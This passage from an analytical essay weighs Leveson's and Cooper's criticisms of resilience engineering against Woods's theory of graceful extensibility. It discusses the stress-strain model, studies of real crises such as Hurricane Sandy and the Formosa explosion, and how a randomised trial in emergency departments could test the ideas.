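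Leveson's criticism is a good answer to anyone who thinks that skilled and flexible staff are enough. Woods's theory allows for it, because operators with no usable controls have no capacity for maneuver left. But Leveson specifies more fully than Woods what a designer should provide.

### How far the criticism reaches Woods

Leveson wrote both papers against Hollnagel. In the preface to the 2020 version, she explains that other authors have interpreted Safety-II in their own ways, so she relies only on what Hollnagel wrote, mainly two of his books. In the 2026 paper, she also argues with him by name and does not mention Woods.

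The appendix to the 2020 paper probably comes closest to Woods's ideas, although Leveson does not name him there either. She argues that complexity theory suits natural systems such as the weather, whose parts organise themselves. She says engineers know the design of an engineered system, so "it is usually possible to predict the emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that arises from interactions between the parts. She counts a company's management structure among the things that people design.

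Woods does borrow from research on complexity, but the finding he cites from Carlson and Doyle, about robustness and fragility, concerns systems that have designers. He can therefore use it without treating a hospital as a natural system that nobody designed.

Judging from the theory, Leveson's objection that success is undefined also seems weaker against graceful extensibility, which concerns how a system behaves at its limits. A chemical plant that met its quota on an ordinary day would not be an example of graceful extensibility, whether or not it polluted a river.

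Provan and colleagues define safety as a system's ability to perform its purpose "whilst preventing harm to persons". By this definition, the polluting plant is not safe if its pollution hurts anyone. The definition is still narrower than Leveson's, which covers any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable. The Mars missions that failed in 1999 carried no crew, so their loss would count as a safety failure under her definition but not theirs.

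Her point about learning from success partly applies to Woods. Provan and colleagues want organisations to learn from cases in which people adapted successfully to a surprise. Such cases reveal more about a system's limits than uneventful days do, because something had started to go wrong. But the people involved may have been lucky, and outcome bias affects judgments of success as well as failure. An investigator who knows that a crew landed safely may judge its decisions too kindly.

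Woods is most open to the criticism that he misdescribes engineers. The paper he wrote with Provan adopts Hollnagel's label "Safety-I" and traces the approach to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which Leveson says never influenced engineering. Still, its version of Safety-I is more recognisable than Hollnagel's, since it begins with hazard analysis and ranks eliminating a hazard above other controls. The paper also recommends Leveson's own accident model, STAMP, as one possible method for safety professionals. It appeared online in November 2019, months before Leveson's paper, so it cannot be a reply to her.

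She and Woods also differ over production pressure. Leveson says that safety and productivity conflict only in the short term, because accidents are so expensive. Woods and Cook put such conflicts at the centre of their account, and the captain at Dryden had to decide in the short term. Leveson's 2026 paper is closer to their view, describing doctors and nurses in busy outpatient surgery units who often waive safety checks to keep patients moving.

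### Centralized control and guided adaptability

Provan and colleagues state Woods's position on control most clearly. They contrast two ways of managing safety. Under centralized control, managers and specialists decide in advance what is safe and try to make the work match the plan. Under guided adaptability, they still plan, but they expect the plan to be incomplete and help people adjust it safely. Provan and colleagues describe the change from the first approach to the second as a move from "plan and conform" to "plan and revise".

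They say that an organisation needs four capacities for this: anticipation, readiness to respond, synchronization and proactive learning. In a hypothetical hospital, pharmacists anticipate that the usual supplier of a drug might fail, so they keep a reserve. When the shortage comes, they synchronize the wards by telling each one what the others are using instead. A safety professional watches how the nurses cope, stops a dangerous substitution and spreads a safe one. Afterwards the hospital revises its plan. If managers had just insisted on the old protocol, nurses would probably have worked around it without telling anyone.

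The paper is inconsistent about how the two approaches relate. It calls guided adaptability "diametrically opposed" to centralized control in one place, but later says that guided adaptability builds on its foundations. The second description fits better because the paper's proposals keep planning and hazard analysis.

Cooper cites research on deep-sea fishing, where skippers who decide alone keep fishing as conditions worsen, and where formal safety structures are associated with half the rate of fatal incidents. He calls the skippers' behaviour resilience engineering in action. But it doesn't resemble guided adaptability, in which someone with an independent view of the risk could tell the skipper to turn back. The example is still a fair warning against leaving all decisions to people under pressure to produce.

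### How much can designers foresee?

Leveson and Provan and colleagues disagree about how much danger remains once designers have done their work well. Leveson thinks designers can usually predict how an engineered system will behave. She does not believe they can foresee everything, says she has never met an engineer who does, and accepts that there will always be limits to how much resilience anyone can design into a system. Provan and colleagues do not think planning is useless, but they call plans and procedures "inherently flawed" and say that only people can adapt to a complex and changing world.

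The answer affects how an organisation should spend its money. Suppose a hospital can afford either to redesign its equipment or to keep spare staff. In this invented example, redesign would prevent 80% of the harm from hazards that analysts can list in advance, and spare staff would prevent 40% of the harm from everything else. Redesign is the better choice if the listed hazards cause more than a third of all the harm. The real share surely varies. It is probably high for harm involving tubes and connectors, and lower for a hospital facing a new disease.

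Accident cases are a poor guide to that share, because hindsight bias affects judgements about designers as well as operators. Leveson says that hazard analysis could have identified the flaw at Fukushima, and she may be right, but everyone now knows which equipment flooded. A fairer test would have analysts record the hazards they find in working plants, then compare the list with what later goes wrong. Woods's theory needs the same kind of test.

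Leveson's broadest evidence is aviation's record. The industry has reduced accidents to very low levels, while workplace safety and health care have made less progress. She attributes the difference to safety engineering that covers the whole system. The comparison is not controlled, however, and airlines differ from hospitals in many other ways. For example, they fly a small number of standard aircraft and can cancel a flight in bad weather, whereas an emergency department has to treat whoever arrives. Much of aviation's improvement also came under the older methods, which traced linear chains of causes, so its record is weaker evidence for Safety-III than for safety engineering in general. Aviation has also long drawn on research into how pilots work, from Fitts and Jones's study of cockpits to the NASA work on flight-deck automation that Woods led.

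## Field studies and measurement: does it work, and can it be tested?

Accident cases and aviation's record cannot isolate the effect of one idea about safety, so Cooper asks for experiments. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, he says that New-View writers have published nothing of the form "we did this, and the results are", and that no peer-reviewed evidence shows that their ideas reduce workplace injuries. He complains that the ideas have spread anyway, even to safety regulators in Australia, Britain, the Netherlands and New Zealand.

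### The reviews behind the charge

Cooper calls his article a position paper, and he bases this criticism on other researchers' reviews. In 2018, Patriarca and colleagues reviewed 472 works on resilience engineering, including conference papers and book chapters. According to Cooper, they reported none that demonstrated an effect on safety performance. In 2017, Pillay reviewed 46 works specifically about safety management and concluded that quantitative studies of whether resilience engineering is useful for managing safety were "entirely missing from the literature".

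Pillay's conclusion is the better evidence because it answers Cooper's question. A review of the topics a field studies may leave out results, and Cooper doesn't explain how either review found its material or what would have counted as an effect. But an earlier search, reported in *Images Of Resilience*, had a similar result. Van der Vorm, Van der Beek and colleagues searched the Scopus database and the web in 2010 and 2011 and found mostly descriptive or conceptual papers. They were trying to build a tool for measuring resilience, so they were not hostile to the idea.

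Cooper was therefore probably right that nobody had shown a reduction in workplace injuries. But he exaggerated when he called the field "entirely theoretical". Woods and others had already studied hospitals and companies during real crises, though those studies have serious limits.

### Fishing boats and workplace deaths

Cooper's own evidence is weaker. His comparison of deep-sea fishing with and without formal safety structures combines findings from separate studies, and the boats had no resilience programme. The comparison supports formal safety structures, but Woods wants those too and designed one for NASA.

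Fishing is also an odd example. *Resilience Engineering - Theoretical and Practical Reflections on a 20-Year Journey* (Herrera, Praetorius and colleagues, 2025) cites Dekker's observation that the argument for flexibility in fisheries rests on accepting danger rather than on safety. A proper test at sea would take boats that already had formal structures and give resilience training to the crews of half of them.

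Cooper also misstates the share of American workers who died of work injuries in 2019, giving it as 0.000000008%. The correct figure is about 0.004%, or roughly 4 deaths per 100,000 workers, which is more than 500,000 times higher. He seems to have divided one death, instead of all 5,333, by the workforce of 125 million, and then added a percent sign without multiplying by 100.

The mistake doesn't affect his next calculation, that 125,000 workers would have died if only 99.9% had remained unharmed. That calculation is a fair warning against being satisfied with a high success rate, but it isn't evidence about whether teaching people to adapt prevents deaths.

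Cooper's last piece of evidence comes from Australian construction companies, which have used "positive performance indicators" since 1994 to track what they do to manage safety. He says these show that positive capacities don't predict safety. But he also explains that the indicators mostly measured processes and were rarely linked reliably to injuries. Weak indicators would produce that result whether or not the capacities mattered. The companies also started using them ten years before the first resilience engineering symposium, so they can hardly have been testing its ideas. Cooper makes a good argument that supporters had not proved their case, but he doesn't give good evidence that resilience engineering fails.

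### The stress-strain model

Woods tried to make resilience measurable in 2008, 12 years before Cooper's article, when he and John Wreathall adapted the stress-strain plot. Engineers make this plot by pulling on a metal bar and recording how far it stretches under each load. At first the bar stretches evenly and would spring back if they let go. Under a heavier load it deforms permanently, and eventually it breaks.

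Woods and Wreathall replaced the load with the demands on an organisation, and the stretching of the bar with what the organisation does to meet them. Kitchen Soap's *Fundamental*, a post on a web engineer's blog, quotes their chapter at length. In the first part of the plot, the "uniform response region", the organisation's existing plans, procedures, training and staff are enough to meet demand. In the "extra" region beyond it, these are no longer enough and gaps appear in the work. People fill the gaps with extra effort, borrowed resources and new tactics. If they run out of ways to do this while demand is still rising, the organisation reaches its failure point.

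On such a plot, a brittle organisation would be one that fails soon after leaving the uniform region. Woods later described a "transition zone" at the edge of what a system can do, again comparing it to materials that fracture under stress.

In an invented example, an emergency department has enough nurses on duty for 48 patients. To care for the next six, the nurse in charge has to find six extra nurse-hours by calling people in from home. The six after that take 18 nurse-hours, or three per patient instead of one, because she has to borrow nurses who don't know the department. The curve on the plot has become flatter, which suggests that the department is approaching its limit. A count of injuries would not show this, because no patient has come to harm yet.

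To draw this curve, researchers need to know the demand on the department, its normal capacity, and everything the staff did beyond that capacity. Hospitals record the number of patients well, but 48 people with burns need more care than 48 with sprained ankles. Improvised work is harder to capture because staff often don't write it down.

The failure point is the hardest part to measure. An engineer can break a dozen identical bars to predict when the next one will break, but nobody can overload a hospital until it collapses, and no two hospitals are identical. A hospital also changes after each crisis, as staff learn from it or leave. Woods and Wreathall suggest something researchers could check more easily, which they call calibration: whether managers and teams know how close they are to failure.

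In 2013, Woods, Chan and Wreathall presented the model as a way to operationalize Hollnagel's four "cornerstones" of resilience: responding, monitoring, anticipating and learning. The link to the cornerstones does not validate the model, because Hollnagel derived them through pragmatic reasoning rather than from data, as Herrera and colleagues point out.

Hollnagel's tool for assessing the cornerstones is a questionnaire, the Resilience Analysis Grid. Patriarca (2021), in *Resilience Engineering for Sociotechnical Safety Management*, describes how analysts adapt a standard set of questions to an organisation, ask its staff to rate it, and combine the ratings in a star-shaped chart. The chart shows what staff believe about their organisation. Researchers would have to compare the scores with how organisations later performed under pressure to test whether those beliefs are accurate.

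Stephens, Woods and colleagues, in *Colliding Dilemmas*, applied the stress-strain idea to emergency departments that were running out of room. They found that hospital units used three kinds of strategy:

- defensive, in which a unit gains room at another's expense, as when intensive care refuses an emergency patient until laboratory tests are finished;
- autonomous, in which it reorganises its own work, as when one department set up an area where a single nurse could monitor up to six psychiatric patients;
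- cooperative, in which units share resources, as when a department gave one of its five treatment areas to patients waiting for a ward bed, and the wards provided the nurses.

Stephens and colleagues suggest that defensive strategies are generally bad for the hospital as a whole, but they leave validation to future work. The outcome studies they cite have mixed results. Critically ill patients did worse when they waited longer for intensive care, but another study found that admitted patients did no worse when emergency departments moved them into ward hallways. Stephens and colleagues class both practices as defensive, so that label alone does not predict harm. The studies show that researchers can measure how a particular adaptation affects patients.

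Other researchers have quantified the materials analogy for computers and simulations. *Quantifying Cyber-Resilience Against Resource-Exhaustion Attacks* (2014) defines resilience using the area under the stress-strain curve and tests the definition on a simple queueing problem in a network. *Multidimensional approach to complex system resilience analysis* adds stress as a dimension and applies the result to a simulated network. Demand in a queue has an obvious unit, and researchers can overload a simulation whenever they like. None of this work tests whether a curve drawn for a hospital or an airline predicts when that organization will fail. For now, the model is probably more useful as a way to think about capacity than as a way to predict failure.

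### Hurricane Sandy and the Formosa explosion

Woods's best-known evidence comes from organisations in real crises. Deary, Walker and Woods spent a year on a case study of a major American transportation company that Hurricane Sandy disrupted in 2012. According to Ohio State University's *How one Transportation Business Survived Hurricane Sandy* (2013), they identified strategies that helped the company maintain safety and meet customer demand. A key strategy was setting up a team to manage its response to the weather.

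This is a plausible account of how the company coped, and other companies could copy the idea. But the researchers can't tell from this case how much the team helped. They would need a similar company that faced the storm without such a team, or records of how this one handled a similar storm before it had one. They also knew that the company had come through, and knowing that makes its decisions look better.

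The case also shows how hard the stress-strain model would be to use. A weather team would belong to the uniform region if the company had planned for it, but to the extra region if managers improvised it as the storm approached. Two researchers who disagreed about which had happened would draw different curves for the same company.

The second case is an explosion of coloured powder at a water park in Taiwan, the Formosa Fun Coast, on 27 June 2015. It injured 499 people, most of them with serious burns, and within six hours they were in 36 hospitals. In *Coping With a Mass Casualty*, Chuang, Woods and colleagues (2019) studied how one of the first hospitals to receive patients adapted despite lacking adequate capacity for them. A follow-up, *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* (Chuang, Woods and colleagues, 2021), drew on interviews with clinicians at four of these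 hospitals and proposed a new approach to planning for disasters that exceed even a hospital's surge capacity, the extra room it has prepared for a sudden rush of patients.

A planner can learn from interviews like these who made decisions, which rules staff set aside and what they ran out of first, none of which is in the official emergency plan. But the interviews can't show how many patients would have died if the staff had kept to the plan.

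Lin, Chao and colleagues (2019) report in *Patients' survival rates and their correlated factors in the prehospital setting* that 15 of the 499 casualties, or 3%, had died by the end of 2015, even though Taiwan's medical system lacked the resources to treat so many burns. Survival also depends on the patients' ages, the extent of their burns and the months of treatment that followed, so the low death toll cannot be credited only to the staff who improvised on the first night.

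Thirty-six hospitals responded to the same explosion, so researchers could in principle compare those that adapted in different ways. Deaths would be a poor measure, because there were fewer than half as many deaths as hospitals. How long each patient waited for treatment would be more informative, if researchers adjusted for the severity of burns and for transfers between hospitals.

Woods cites both cases in his 2018 paper on graceful extensibility. They probably helped shape the theory, so they can't serve as independent tests of it.

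### Newer evidence

Herrera and colleagues reviewed the field's first two decades in 2025, drawing on selected publications and their own experience. Such a review would probably mention any experiments that had followed Cooper's article, but they still see a "need for more solid empirical evidence" that the measures recommended to managers improve everyday work. They say that most research consists of case studies and that researchers usually analyse resilience after the event, although the field advocates being proactive. In shipping, much of the work remains conceptual.

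Health care has made the most progress in turning the ideas into tools. Herrera and colleagues describe several that help staff discuss how they adapt and why their work usually succeeds, and report that studies in Norway and Sweden found them "well-received". Staff will not use a tool they dislike, so their approval matters, but it does not show that the tools make patients safer. Policy seems to have moved faster than the evidence, since Herrera and colleagues also say that the World Health Organization, the European Union and national health ministries have included resilience engineering principles in key documents, partly in the hope of reducing harm to patients.

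Herrera and colleagues report that approaches based on Woods's theory of graceful extensibility are also beginning to yield strategies that improve adaptive capacity in software engineering and railways. They mention a 2021 study by Cook and Long in which people at an internet business compared their responses to difficult incidents and adjusted how they shared capacity. This comes closer to testing the theory than another account of a disaster would. But greater adaptive capacity does not necessarily mean less harm, and Herrera and colleagues do not report any reduction in injuries or deaths. Their paper is not a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant trials.

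Some researchers now use outcomes that hospitals already record. *An integrated statistical model of Emergency Department length of stay* (Ross, Murrells and colleagues, 2019) uses ideas from resilient health care to model how long patients stay. Kuvrag's master's thesis, *Resilience Engineering in Healthcare* (2025), uses performance indicators to study how emergency departments adapted to COVID-19, for example by introducing rapid assessment areas and point-of-care tests. The pandemic also changed many other things, including who came to hospital, so it would be hard to attribute a change in waiting times to any one adaptation.

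These studies make it harder to dismiss resilience engineering as pure theory, but they don't provide the evidence of fewer injuries that Cooper asked for.

### A fair test when accidents are rare

One of several tests Cooper suggests would use the public reports of more than 30 companies that had adopted New-View methods, covering several years before and after the change, and compare them with those of similar companies that had not. The design is sensible, but it could not rely on death counts, because at the average American rate, 30 companies with 1,000 workers each would have only slightly more than one death a year in total.

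To have about an 80% chance of detecting that a programme halves deaths, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly a million worker-years with the programme and another million without it. That would mean following 40 companies of 10,000 workers each for five years. The same arithmetic applies to conventional safety programmes, so a lack of proof that a programme prevents deaths is weak evidence against it.

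Lesser injuries are more common, but companies don't always report them honestly. Cooper himself lists suppressing reports and making injuries look less severe among the "dark arts" of workplace safety. If a resilience programme encouraged people to speak up, recorded injuries might rise while actual injuries fell.

Researchers could avoid some of these difficulties by studying surges of patients in emergency departments, which happen far more often than disasters. If 20 departments each had one surge a week, there would be about 1,000 a year to study. Researchers could record how long the sickest patients waited, how early staff called for help and how many extra hours they worked. Cooper rightly warns that such measures can't replace counts of injuries, since people may still get hurt when an indicator looks good. The study should also count harm to patients, even if there is too little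 of it for a firm conclusion.

The departments could start the programme in random order, with those still waiting serving as the comparison. All of them would keep their existing safety procedures. This would address another of Cooper's objections, that companies adopting the New View go on using conventional methods, so nobody can tell which approach produced the results. The departments still waiting should also receive the same amount of money to spend on ordinary staffing. Otherwise a good result might only show that extra resources help.

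Woods's theory of graceful extensibility implies that the programme should help mainly when a department is close to saturation. To test this, researchers would need to estimate each department's remaining capacity before every surge. If the programme shortened waits on quiet days but not during surges, the result would count against the theory, although hospitals might still want the programme.
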